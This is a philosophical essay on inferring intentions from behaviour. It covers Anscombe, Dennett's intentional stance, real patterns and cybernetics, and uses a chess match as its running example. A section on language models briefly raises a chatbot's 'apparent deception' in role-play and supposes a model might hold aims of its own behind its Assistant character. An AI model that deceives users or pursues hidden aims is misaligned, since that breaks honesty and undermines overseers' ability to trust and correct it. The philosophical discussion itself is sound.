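# Attributing intentions to agents from their behaviour

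## What it means to attribute an intention

To attribute an intention to someone is to say what they are committed to doing, or what they are acting to achieve. People do this all the time. A driver sees a cyclist glance over her shoulder and drift towards the middle of the road, and concludes that she means to turn. A jury decides whether a man who fired a gun meant to kill. Zoologists describe a chimpanzee as trying to get at food, and newspapers report that a government intends to raise taxes. In most of these cases the attribution rests on behaviour, because nobody can observe an intention directly.

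What makes an attribution of intention true is a question for the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Donald Davidson, in a 1963 paper, gave the subject its modern form by trying to explain action through the idea of doing something intentionally. Anscombe thought that an enquiry into someone's intentions should start from what they actually do. Holton quotes the passage in *Anscombe II*, a set of lecture notes on her book. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is only evidence of an intention, or whether having the intention just consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways.

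### A match of ten games

Suppose Ana and Ben play ten games of chess. Ben's rating is 400 points below Ana's. He wins one and loses nine. Did he intend to win?

Chess ratings come from a system that Arpad Elo (1903–92) devised and that FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted in 1970. The gap between two players' ratings fixes an expected score for each, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The formula, which Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out for American tournaments, comes to this:

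E = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The difference is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For Ben it is 400, so his expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09 of a point per game, and Ana's is about 0.91. Berg expresses the same relation as odds in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, where a player rated 400 points higher should be ten times as likely to win.

Over ten games Ben's expected score is therefore about 0.91 points, so his actual score of 1 is ordinary. If we ignore draws and treat the games as independent, he had a 61% chance of winning at least one. FIDE's official table (2023) gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.08 per game at this rating gap, instead of 0.09. Under FIDE's rules, an established adult player rated below 2400 would gain four rating points from Ben's result.

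The formula is an approximation. Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or higher and found players facing much stronger opponents did slightly better than it predicts. Draws complicate things more. Berg's fitted model implies that a player rated 2000 and one rated 2400 draw about one game in eight. Each draw is worth half a point, so the weaker player's chance of an outright win must be well under 0.09. The example ignores draws so that 0.09 can stand for Ben's chance of winning any one game.

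The formula uses only two ratings. Ben's score is equally consistent with his having fought for every point and with his having taken money to lose and won once to avoid suspicion.

### Belief, desire, goal, trying, intention

Philosophers distinguish several terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. Ben's beliefs are what he takes to be true, such as that Ana is the stronger player and that her bishop attacks his rook. His desires are what he would like to be the case, and they can conflict, as when he wants to win but also wants to be home by six. A goal is the state of affairs that behaviour aims at, whether or not the agent reaches it. Checkmating Ana may have been Ben's goal in all ten games, though he managed it only once.

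Trying is acting in order to bring something about, whether or not the agent succeeds or is confident of succeeding. Davidson gives the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. The man cannot tell whether the writing is reaching the tenth sheet, but he knows that he is trying to make ten copies.

Intention is stronger than desire because it involves commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers broadly agree that whoever intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in a thin sense of "want" that covers a person who acts reluctantly and out of duty. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. Late in a bad game, Ben may want to resign more than he wants to play on but still be undecided. Until he settles the matter, he has no intention either way. Michael Bratman made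 being settled on an action central to his theory of intentions as plans.

The relation between intention and belief is much less settled. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say that one intends to do something but might not do it, and some philosophers conclude that intending to do something involves believing that one will. Others point to a forgetful person who intends to post the bills on the way to work but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. The disagreement matters for Ben, who has good reason before every game to expect a loss.

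If Ben says beforehand, "I am going to lose", he may be predicting a loss or declaring an intention to lose. The natural way to find out is to ask for his reasons. If he answers "She is 400 points stronger", he is giving evidence that he will lose, whereas "her father is paying me" is a reason for losing on purpose. Anscombe considered a similar case about failing an exam. She seems to have concluded that the contrast between evidence and reasons for acting could not define the difference between prediction and intention, though *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* finds no argument for that conclusion at this stage of her book.

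### Three uses of one word

Anscombe began by distinguishing three ways people talk about intention. They talk about intending to do something later, as when Ben intends on Monday to open with his queen's pawn on Saturday. They also talk about doing something intentionally, as when Ben pushes the pawn on Saturday rather than accidentally knocking it forward with his sleeve. Finally, they talk about the further intention with which someone acts, as when Ben pushes the pawn with the intention of controlling the centre of the board. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has a different meaning in each use, and philosophers have tried ever since to explain how the three uses are related.

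Most philosophers now treat intention as a mental state and use it to explain the other uses of the word. Davidson came to hold a view of this kind in 1978 because of cases in which a person intends to do something but has not yet acted. For example, someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. If the state of intending can exist without any behaviour, it is presumably also present when the reviewer sits down to write.

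Anscombe instead took intentional action as the basic notion, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* summarises her, and held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. If Ben is asked why he moved his rook, he can answer "To attack her queen". Even if he says "No particular reason", he accepts the question, but if he says "I hadn't noticed that I did", he rejects it. On this view, "intentional" does not refer to something extra that accompanies the movement of the hand. Later writers in her tradition, including Michael Thompson, hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far.

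Mistakes are awkward for this position. A man who intends to walk home by the shortest route may take a wrong turning. He is then either no longer on the way to doing what he intends, or on the way to something now impossible. If the latter, it is hard to explain what connects his steps with that impossible outcome except the intention in his mind. Thompson's side has a partial answer, that being "on the way" can require very little, but the less it requires, the less it seems like something an onlooker could see.

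The two approaches differ on what an observer of Ben is doing. If intention is a mental state, the observer infers it from his moves, which can mislead. If intending is action under way, an observer who sees correctly what Ben is doing has already seen what he intends. This probably does not make the observer's job easier, since "playing for a win" and "going through the motions" are both possible descriptions of what he is doing, and choosing between them takes as much interpretation as before.

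Another difficulty is that a correct description of what someone did may not describe what they meant to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a person comes home, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, this is a single event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". Likewise, Ben may intentionally attack the queen with his rook move and unintentionally expose his own king.

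Saying that someone did something intentionally does not always mean that he intended it. For example, a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his wages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he intends to pump the water and poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends to harm them.

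### Intention and "intentionality"

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for something much broader than having intentions. In the sense that Franz Brentano brought into modern philosophy in 1874, it is the capacity of mental states to be about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. Ben's belief that Ana is strong is about Ana, and his dread of the tenth game is about that game. His intention to win also has intentionality, as do his hopes, fears and memories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, intentions have a distinctive role in producing action.

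An observer who thinks that Ben intends to win has a belief about another person's state of mind. Philosophers call this higher-order intentionality. In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have beliefs of this kind, and their paper began decades of research on how animals and children attribute mental states to others.

### Whether something is an agent, and what it intends

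Nobody doubts that Ben is an agent, meaning something that acts for its own ends. The open question is which ends he had on the day. With other things, we first have to ask whether they are agents at all. Suppose Ana played against a spinner with eleven equal sectors, one of which counted as a defeat for her. The spinner would have the same expected score as Ben and could easily finish with the same record, but it would make no sense to ask what it intended. It would not be silly to ask this about a chess program, although many philosophers would still decline to answer.

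People easily attribute intentions to things that have none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of moving geometrical shapes, and the viewers readily described what the shapes wanted and meant to do. An observer may therefore think of a goal easily when watching something move, but this is poor evidence that the thing has that goal.

Some philosophers, though, deliberately join the two questions. On the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, so every agent must be capable of having intentions. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance consists in predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he attributes both agency and mental states where this succeeds. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who also require the system to have the right internal states. Barandiaran and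 colleagues, in 2009 work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separate the questions. They define a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal. On this definition, bacteria qualify without representing any goal. If this account is right, a bacterium can be an agent without having any intention to attribute to it.

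### What an observer could consult

Back at the chessboard, someone who wants to know whether Ben intended to win has several places to look.

- The results. Ben won once and lost nine times. The results test identifies a system's purpose with what it regularly brings about, and what Ben regularly brought about was a loss.
- The moves. Perhaps the assumption that Ben wants to win predicts them well, game after game, including the games he lost. The predictability test, which derives from Dennett, relies on success of this sort.
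- What Ben would have done under other conditions. Had Ana left her queen undefended, would he have taken it? The changed-conditions test asks whether his behaviour would shift suitably when different actions served the goal.
- What goes on in Ben's head. On the inner-state test he intended to win only if a state of the right kind inside him produced the moves.
- What Ben says. He may know his own mind better than any spectator does. He may also be lying, or flattering himself.

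For many people, these sources agree and nobody needs to choose among them. In Ben's match, the results already suggest one intention, while his moves may suggest another.

It matters which of them is right partly because blame can depend on intention. If two players each lose nine games, one through lack of skill and the other deliberately for money, only the second has cheated, though their score sheets may be identical. According to the doctrine of double effect in ethics, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even where it would be wrong to intend the same harm. The man at the pump is a hard case for anyone who uses that distinction as an excuse. The difference between preparing to do something and beginning to do it may also matter in criminal law.

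Knowing an agent's intention also helps predict what it will do. If Ben is playing to win, Ana should expect him to take her queen if she leaves it undefended in the eleventh game, but if someone is paying him to lose, she probably doesn't need to protect it.

Whether animals and machines have intentions at all can depend on the criterion chosen. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff would attribute such states to an animal wherever they best explain its behaviour, though, as Kim Sterelny has argued, a simple drive sometimes explains the behaviour just as well as a desire. A follower of Dennett has no obvious reason to deny that machines have intentions, while a realist first needs to know whether they have the right internal states. Barandiaran and colleagues are stricter and also require an agent to maintain itself through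 its own metabolism. The strongest chess engines in Berg's data have ratings near 3,500, far above any human player's. Such an engine can have intentions on Dennett's criterion, just as Ben does, but it lacks the agency that Barandiaran and colleagues would grant a bacterium.

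## The intentional stance: agents as systems that beliefs and desires predict

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) developed his criterion using the example of a chess-playing computer. He described three methods, which he called stances, that a human opponent might use to predict the computer's next move. They differ in how much the predictor has to know and in what can go wrong.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

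The physical stance predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical condition and the laws of nature. The predictor traces the electrical signals from the input through every circuit until they print a move. In principle this would work on any object, but a chess computer has too many variables, and people mostly use the method for breakdowns. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that an unplugged machine will not reply.

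The design stance assumes that the machine will work as designed. A person who has the program can work out the machine's answer to any move by following the instructions step by step, without knowing what the machine is made of. Most of us predict alarm clocks this way. The prediction fails if a part breaks, and the method becomes impractical once the design is too complicated to follow. According to Dennett, the best chess programs had already reached that point in 1971, even for the people who wrote them.

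That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent works out the best move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and whatever information the machine has, and expects the machine to play it. She needs no access to circuits or code. Her prediction can fail in every way that a design-stance prediction can, and in some new ones. The program may have weaknesses, the position may have no single best move, or she may play worse than the machine and miss the move it finds. Dennett added that an opponent was always free to refuse to take the intentional stance towards the machine and "accept its checkmates".

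Engines have since become so strong that even good players often cannot foresee their moves. If Ana always could, she would play as well as they do, but she can still foresee that an engine will beat her. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981; later chapter 2 of *The Intentional Stance*, 1987) gives a similar example. We cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be very confident that he will side with the unions against his party. In an ordinary chess position, the stance rarely singles out one move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have some merit.

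### The recipe, and one of Ben's moves

*True Believers* describes the method as a series of steps. Suppose Ana's bishop attacks Ben's rook in the fourth game, and it is Ben's turn.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Here that means treating Ben as someone who will do what makes sense to him.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. Ben is looking at the board, so he believes that the bishop attacks his rook and that a rook is worth more than a bishop.
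3. Work out what it ought to want. People who sit down to a rated game ordinarily want to win it, so Ben wants to keep the rook.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants if its beliefs are true. Unless he has something stronger elsewhere, Ben will move the rook, take the bishop or block its path.

If Ben has forty legal moves, perhaps six of them do one of these things. Without knowing anything about his brain, a spectator can predict that he will probably play one of those six.

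Much of this method depends on judging what an agent ought to believe and desire. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that are relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun and then says that he didn't know it was loaded, hardly anyone will believe him. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may mistakenly think that there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one and believes that he does. The desires to ascribe start with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever the agent believes is a means to these. A desire for something harmful or bizarre also needs a special explanation.

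Suppose Ben ignores the bishop, pushes a pawn on the far side of the board and loses the rook. When a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the agent knew or how he ranked his goals, and only later doubt that he is rational. Ben may have overlooked the bishop or given up the rook for an attack. Or he may have wanted to lose, in which case the money from Ana's father would explain why.

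These explanations depend awkwardly on one another. In Dennett's 1971 example, a man's standing under a tree shows that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Likewise, the lost rook is evidence that Ben overlooked the bishop only if he wanted to win, and evidence that he wanted to lose only if he saw the bishop. Dennett's answer is that, in the long run, people mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have, so errors and perverse desires must be exceptions. This is plausible for Ben's life as a whole, but it does little to settle whether, on this one move, he overlooked the bishop or wanted to lose.

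The recipe has no separate step for intentions, although Dennett lists them among the states that a predictor may ascribe. Presumably Ben intends to win if we predict his behaviour better by assuming he is settled on winning than by assuming he would merely like to win. The two assumptions lead to different predictions. For example, a player who would merely like to win, and who also wants to be home by six, may well offer a draw at half past five in a position he could have won.

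### Predicting from goals and predicting from movements

When Dennett wrote *Intentional Systems*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner was the best-known opponent of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Skinner wanted laws that connect stimuli directly to responses. Dennett imagined a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. An experimenter then moves the bar an inch, so that the mouse can't reach it in four steps. If a law of Skinner's kind connected the stimulus to a series of bodily movements, the mouse would jab its nose into empty air, but anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food expects it to take a fifth step.

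A follower of Skinner could instead describe the response by its effect, as getting the bar to go down. But if a man trained to choose the longer of two displays has learned to produce that effect, he should be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines of equal length look unequal. We would expect him to pick whichever line looks longer to him. Dennett ran neither experiment, though few people would doubt his predictions. The examples suggest that an agent's movements vary while their relation to what the agent wants and believes often stays constant.

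Dennett did not think that the intentional stance explained how mice or people manage to be intelligent. He wrote that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes the rationality that psychology has to explain. He compared this assumption to a loan. A theorist who speaks of a "message" in the brain has assumed something clever enough to read it, and must eventually repay the loan by describing a mechanism that needs no clever reader. Evolution explains in a general way why the stance works on people, since it has shaped them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. Dennett called that answer true but uninformative.

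### All there is to being a believer

Under Dennett's 1971 definition, calling something an intentional system implies that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, but not that it really has them. Our predictions would be the same whether we called what we ascribe "beliefs" or an "information-store".

Ten years later Dennett went much further, writing that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is to being a true believer". On this view, to have a particular belief is for that belief to appear in the interpretation that best predicts the system. The same should go for intentions, so Ben intends to win if the most predictive interpretation of him includes that intention. The interpretation has to cover everything Ben does, and his chess moves are a small part of that. If he pays a cheque from Ana's father into his account on Monday, a good interpretation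 must make sense of that too.

Many people have opposed Dennett's claim. Some object that a thermostat passes the test, or that a machine could pass it by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, as Ned Block imagined. Stephen Stich thought that even people would fail it because they are too irrational. Dennett's early wording raises another difficulty. He had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This seems to imply that an observer clever enough to predict us without attributing beliefs and desires to us could truly say that we have no beliefs.

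### What the Martians would miss

Robert Nozick put this objection as a story about Martians, which Dennett retells. The Martians know so much physics that they can predict the behaviour of every particle on Earth. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and buyers, and they can predict days ahead what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They need neither the intentional nor the design stance, so it looks as if we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with our limitations.

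Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motion of his fingers and the exact vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other finger movements and sounds, his or another broker's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see what all these have in common miss a real pattern, however good their predictions are.

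In a second version, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after they watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband seems to be coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of events, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

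Dennett points out a flaw in his own story, which is that a Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats her as someone who has opinions and wants to win. He could fix this by having the human disguise herself as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw shows that beings who predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another. A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why a pattern in behaviour should count as a pattern of beliefs. The story also relies on the notion of a real pattern without defining it.

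### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Dennett (1991) supplied the definition in *Real Patterns*. He had a computer print six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, producing five black bars across the rectangle. It then altered some of the dots at random. The bars are almost perfect in one rectangle, speckled in others, and no longer visible in the last.

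To transmit a rectangle of 900 black and white dots exactly, one can send the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Often a shorter message is enough, such as "ten black, ten white, repeat" with a list of exceptions. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Data therefore contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

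Information theory shows how much noise such a pattern can survive. If a fraction p of the dots have the wrong colour, the best code for marking the exceptions needs on average this many bits per dot:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With one dot in a hundred wrong, the exceptions take about 73 bits for the whole rectangle. With one in four wrong, they take about 730 bits, so the rule and exceptions together are still shorter than the 900 bits needed to send every dot. When half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, and adding the rule makes the message longer. Dennett suggests naming the exceptional dots one by one, but this takes too many bits for the speckled rectangles. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so 225 exceptions would take about 2,250.

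The same program printed the last rectangle, but Dennett resists saying that it still contains the bars. For him, a pattern has to be something that a possible observer could recognise and use.

An approximate description, such as "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong", is often all we want, and it is closer than an exact copy to how we describe people. Saying that Ben plays to win leaves out his individual blunders and accepts some rate of error. Someone who uses this description to bet on Ben's moves, and allows for the errors in the odds he accepts, should make money. Astrology is different, because nobody gets rich by betting on the patterns it finds, "only by selling the patterns to others".

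Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to connect patterns of dots to minds. The game runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. Nothing about the grid is hidden, and anyone can calculate its future perfectly. Yet small groups of cells called gliders travel across it, and one could in principle build a computer out of such groups and have it play chess against itself. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, on a screen three kilometres wide.

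An uninformed observer would see the machine as a haze of dots. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict the next symbols to emerge by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The chess prediction can go wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, whereas the cell-by-cell prediction never does. I think this is Dennett's best example, because the physics of the grid is simple and fully visible, so nothing hidden could be making the chess description work.

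Jerry Fodor, the philosopher Dennett was mainly arguing against, thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists inside the head, as sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett answered with another example made of dots. He began with blurred clusters, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step specified an edge. Beliefs may similarly look more definite than anything in the brain because we express them in separate, distinct words. The example shows that orderly behaviour does not require matching order inside, though such order may still exist. Dennett had said in 1981 that he expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct.

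### Why beliefs are not useful fictions

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Dennett reports that Peter Smith thought centres of gravity are convenient falsehoods, since the Earth and the Moon are not really two points pulling on each other. Fred Dretske thought they are real. Dennett's answer is that some abstract objects are useful and others aren't. His example of a useless one is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is as exactly defined as any centre of gravity.

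On Dennett's account, beliefs differ from useful fictions. A useful fiction stands in for a truth that we could state more accurately without it. A complete physical description would be more accurate about the particles than talk of beliefs is, but it would leave out the pattern that connects all the ways of ordering 500 shares. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

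Dennett also thinks the pattern has effects. A restaurant in New York that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window will probably draw a bigger crowd than one in Tokyo with the same sign. The beliefs the sign produces predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. Dennett counts finding a difference of this kind as finding a cause. He calls his position mild realism, but declined to say whether it was really realism or instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only tools for prediction.

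### Cases with no fact of the matter

A noisy pattern can have more than one good description. In 1981 Dennett discussed people who seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. In these cases the principles of interpretation give no stable answer. He concluded that there is no fact about exactly what such people believe, though when and why there is no such fact is an objective matter.

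In 1991 Dennett extended the point to people who are not confused. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella differently, and both predict her behaviour far better than chance. Their predictions usually agree but sometimes conflict, once over whether she will take her own life. Each attributes his own errors to noise. If neither can improve his interpretation by studying these errors, Dennett sees no deeper fact that would make one of them right about what Ella believed and wanted. Davidson had compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thought this understated the difference, because Brown and Jones can bet on opposite outcomes.

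Ben could be a case of this sort. Perhaps he took the money while half hoping to win anyway. We could interpret him as playing to win but repeatedly losing his nerve, or as throwing games but sometimes forgetting to. If both interpretations predict his behaviour equally well, then for Dennett the question of what he really intended has no answer. Many people will find that hard to accept, and a disciplinary committee would struggle to report it as a finding.

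Dennett thinks such ties are rare in practice, and he supports this with an analogy he credits to the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated decipherings, and a human life is like a very long message. The analogy helps most with general questions, such as whether Ben likes chess. It helps less with what Ben intended in a single match, because two interpretations that agree almost everywhere can still differ there, as Brown's and Jones's did.

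### Language models

The argument from the chess computer also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. No user can predict a chatbot's reply by doing the arithmetic inside it, and no designer wrote rules that a user could consult to work out the reply. But someone who assumes that the chatbot wants to be helpful and knows the conversation so far can predict quite a lot about its reply.

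Philosophers often call the position behind this argument interpretationism. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, define it roughly as the view that a system has mental states if and only if ascribing them allows efficient, robust and accurate prediction of what it does. They cite Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who applied the view to ChatGPT's desires in 2025. The view requires very little else, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that it does not require consciousness. They apply it to the puzzle of how a language model could introduce a new name for a new thing. This is hard to explain if the model only passes on human text, as a photocopier does, but the puzzle goes away if the model can intend to refer to something.

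Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for evidence in both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are closer to Dennett. They argue that attempts to read beliefs and intentions directly off a model's internal workings are too fragile, and that such research should start from behaviour.

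In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers keeps Dennett's method but drops the claim that made Dennett controversial. He calls his view quasi-interpretivism. It holds that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief, and likewise for quasi-desires. He intends this to leave open whether language models have real beliefs. In effect, he returns to Dennett's 1971 view that it makes no difference what we call the states we ascribe.

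A drawback of this view is that quasi-beliefs may be very common. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn its users' remarks into questions. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet Congdon feels that it differs in kind from a language model and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide who has real beliefs and desires. A defender of Dennett might answer that the quasi-desire predicts very little of what ELIZA does, while its few rules predict all of it. This would explain a large difference in degree between ELIZA and a language model, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks they differ in kind.

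### The model or the character

Even if intentions best predict what a chatbot says in a conversation, those intentions may not belong to the language model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. We can then speak of a chatbot's apparent deception in everyday psychological terms without crediting the model with human characteristics that it lacks. Anthropic describes its Claude models in a similar way. According to its persona selection model, a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

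Keeling and Street argue that such characters have minds of their own, basing their argument directly on *Real Patterns*. In their example, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard whom the queen cannot stand. Roberta is polite and kind, so anyone who predicts the queen's behaviour from Roberta's personality will repeatedly be wrong. The queen's own beliefs and desires predict the game well, which no description of the two players' brains could do in practice. By Dennett's standard, the queen is therefore a real pattern, distinct from Roberta. If Roberta went home and a language model took over with the transcript and the character sheet, the queen would keep scolding the bard.

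This risks attributing minds to too many things, and Keeling and Street try to limit it. Frodo Baggins is predictable too, but a printed book cannot respond to its reader, and there is no answer to what Frodo would do in a scene that Tolkien never wrote. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball called Wilson and has to imagine all its replies. With a chatbot's character, something is actively generating the behaviour, so the user's predictions can fail. The character can refuse a request, for example, or take a story somewhere the user did not expect.

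Suppose Roberta is playing a queen who challenges a bard, played by Callum, to a game of chess. The queen is desperate to win, but Roberta knows it is Callum's birthday and lets him win. The queen's intention to win predicts her insults, and Roberta's intention to lose predicts the moves, so a spectator who attributes intentions to only one of them will mispredict either the insults or the moves. Dennett's approach seems to allow both patterns to be real. With a chatbot, it is much less clear what, if anything, corresponds to Roberta. A language model might have aims of its own behind those of the Assistant character, or it might only produce whatever the character would do next.

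The character may also be less stable than a human player's. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), training steers models towards the Assistant but ties them to it only loosely. Predictions based on the Assistant's traits should therefore work well until the model drifts into another character, when we may have to interpret its behaviour afresh.

Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting character to interpret. As Keeling and Street report his argument, computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may handle successive steps of one conversation, connected only by the text. A patient who sees a new doctor at each visit does not have the same doctor throughout just because each one has read the notes. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model, unlike two doctors, are exact duplicates. When a service switches between different models, they argue that the new model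 takes over the character from the record of the conversation. This reply is weaker because it works only if the new model understands the character well enough to continue it.

Chalmers also locates the quasi-agent in the conversation, as a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, rather than in the model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though machines all over the world maintain it. Simon Goldstein, commenting on pauldfr's Substack, concludes for himself and Lederman that each conversation with a model is roughly its own agent, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. On this account, two people who each ask ChatGPT for a game of chess have different opponents, and one may be playing to win while the other goes easy on a beginner.

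## Judging aims by results

An observer using Dennett's method has to decide what a system ought to believe and want. With the results test, which takes a system's purpose to be whatever it regularly brings about, the observer only has to record outcomes. Someone who doubts that a chatbot has any beliefs can still record whether it won its game, and can keep the same kind of record for a ministry, a thermostat or Ben.

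### Steering by error

The idea of inferring purposes from outward behaviour owes a good deal to weapons research. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside how it works inside. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

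Rosenblueth and colleagues call an object's behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague and relied on examples to show that the distinction was worth keeping. A roulette wheel's makers design it to have no goal. A clock's maker had a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final position. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo steers itself towards the ship, so they counted it as purposeful in its own right.

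The torpedo has negative feedback, which the gun lacks. It receives signals from the ship, and its rudder moves to reduce the gap between its heading and the ship's position. If the ship turns, the gap changes and the rudder moves again. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, though not necessarily until the goal is reached. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight, so it relies on what it saw beforehand.

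This account removed one old objection to talking about purposes in science, that a goal seems to be a later event causing an earlier one. The torpedo's rudder responds to the present error, so the torpedo can be both purposeful and fully deterministic.

The account also allows for failure. Suppose a machine follows a moving light but overshoots. The overshoot strengthens the signal to turn back, so the machine overshoots further the other way, and its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. He regularly spills the water, yet they describe his purpose as unfulfilled, which only makes sense if the purpose was to drink. So although they looked only at outward behaviour,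 they identified its purpose by the direction of the corrections rather than by the result.

### Beer's maxim

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, put it more bluntly: the purpose of a system is what it does. He used the phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and many times afterwards, including in a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). People often shorten it to POSIWID.

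Beer used the maxim because he thought the usual ways of finding out what an organisation is for were unreliable. In the Valladolid passage, which the newsletter post *POSIWID* reproduces, he calls it a "bald fact" and a better starting point than assumptions of good intention, moral judgement or plain ignorance of the circumstances. If a company lists safety among its values and its workers keep getting hurt, an investigator will probably learn more by starting from the accident book than from the list of values. Beer added that there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

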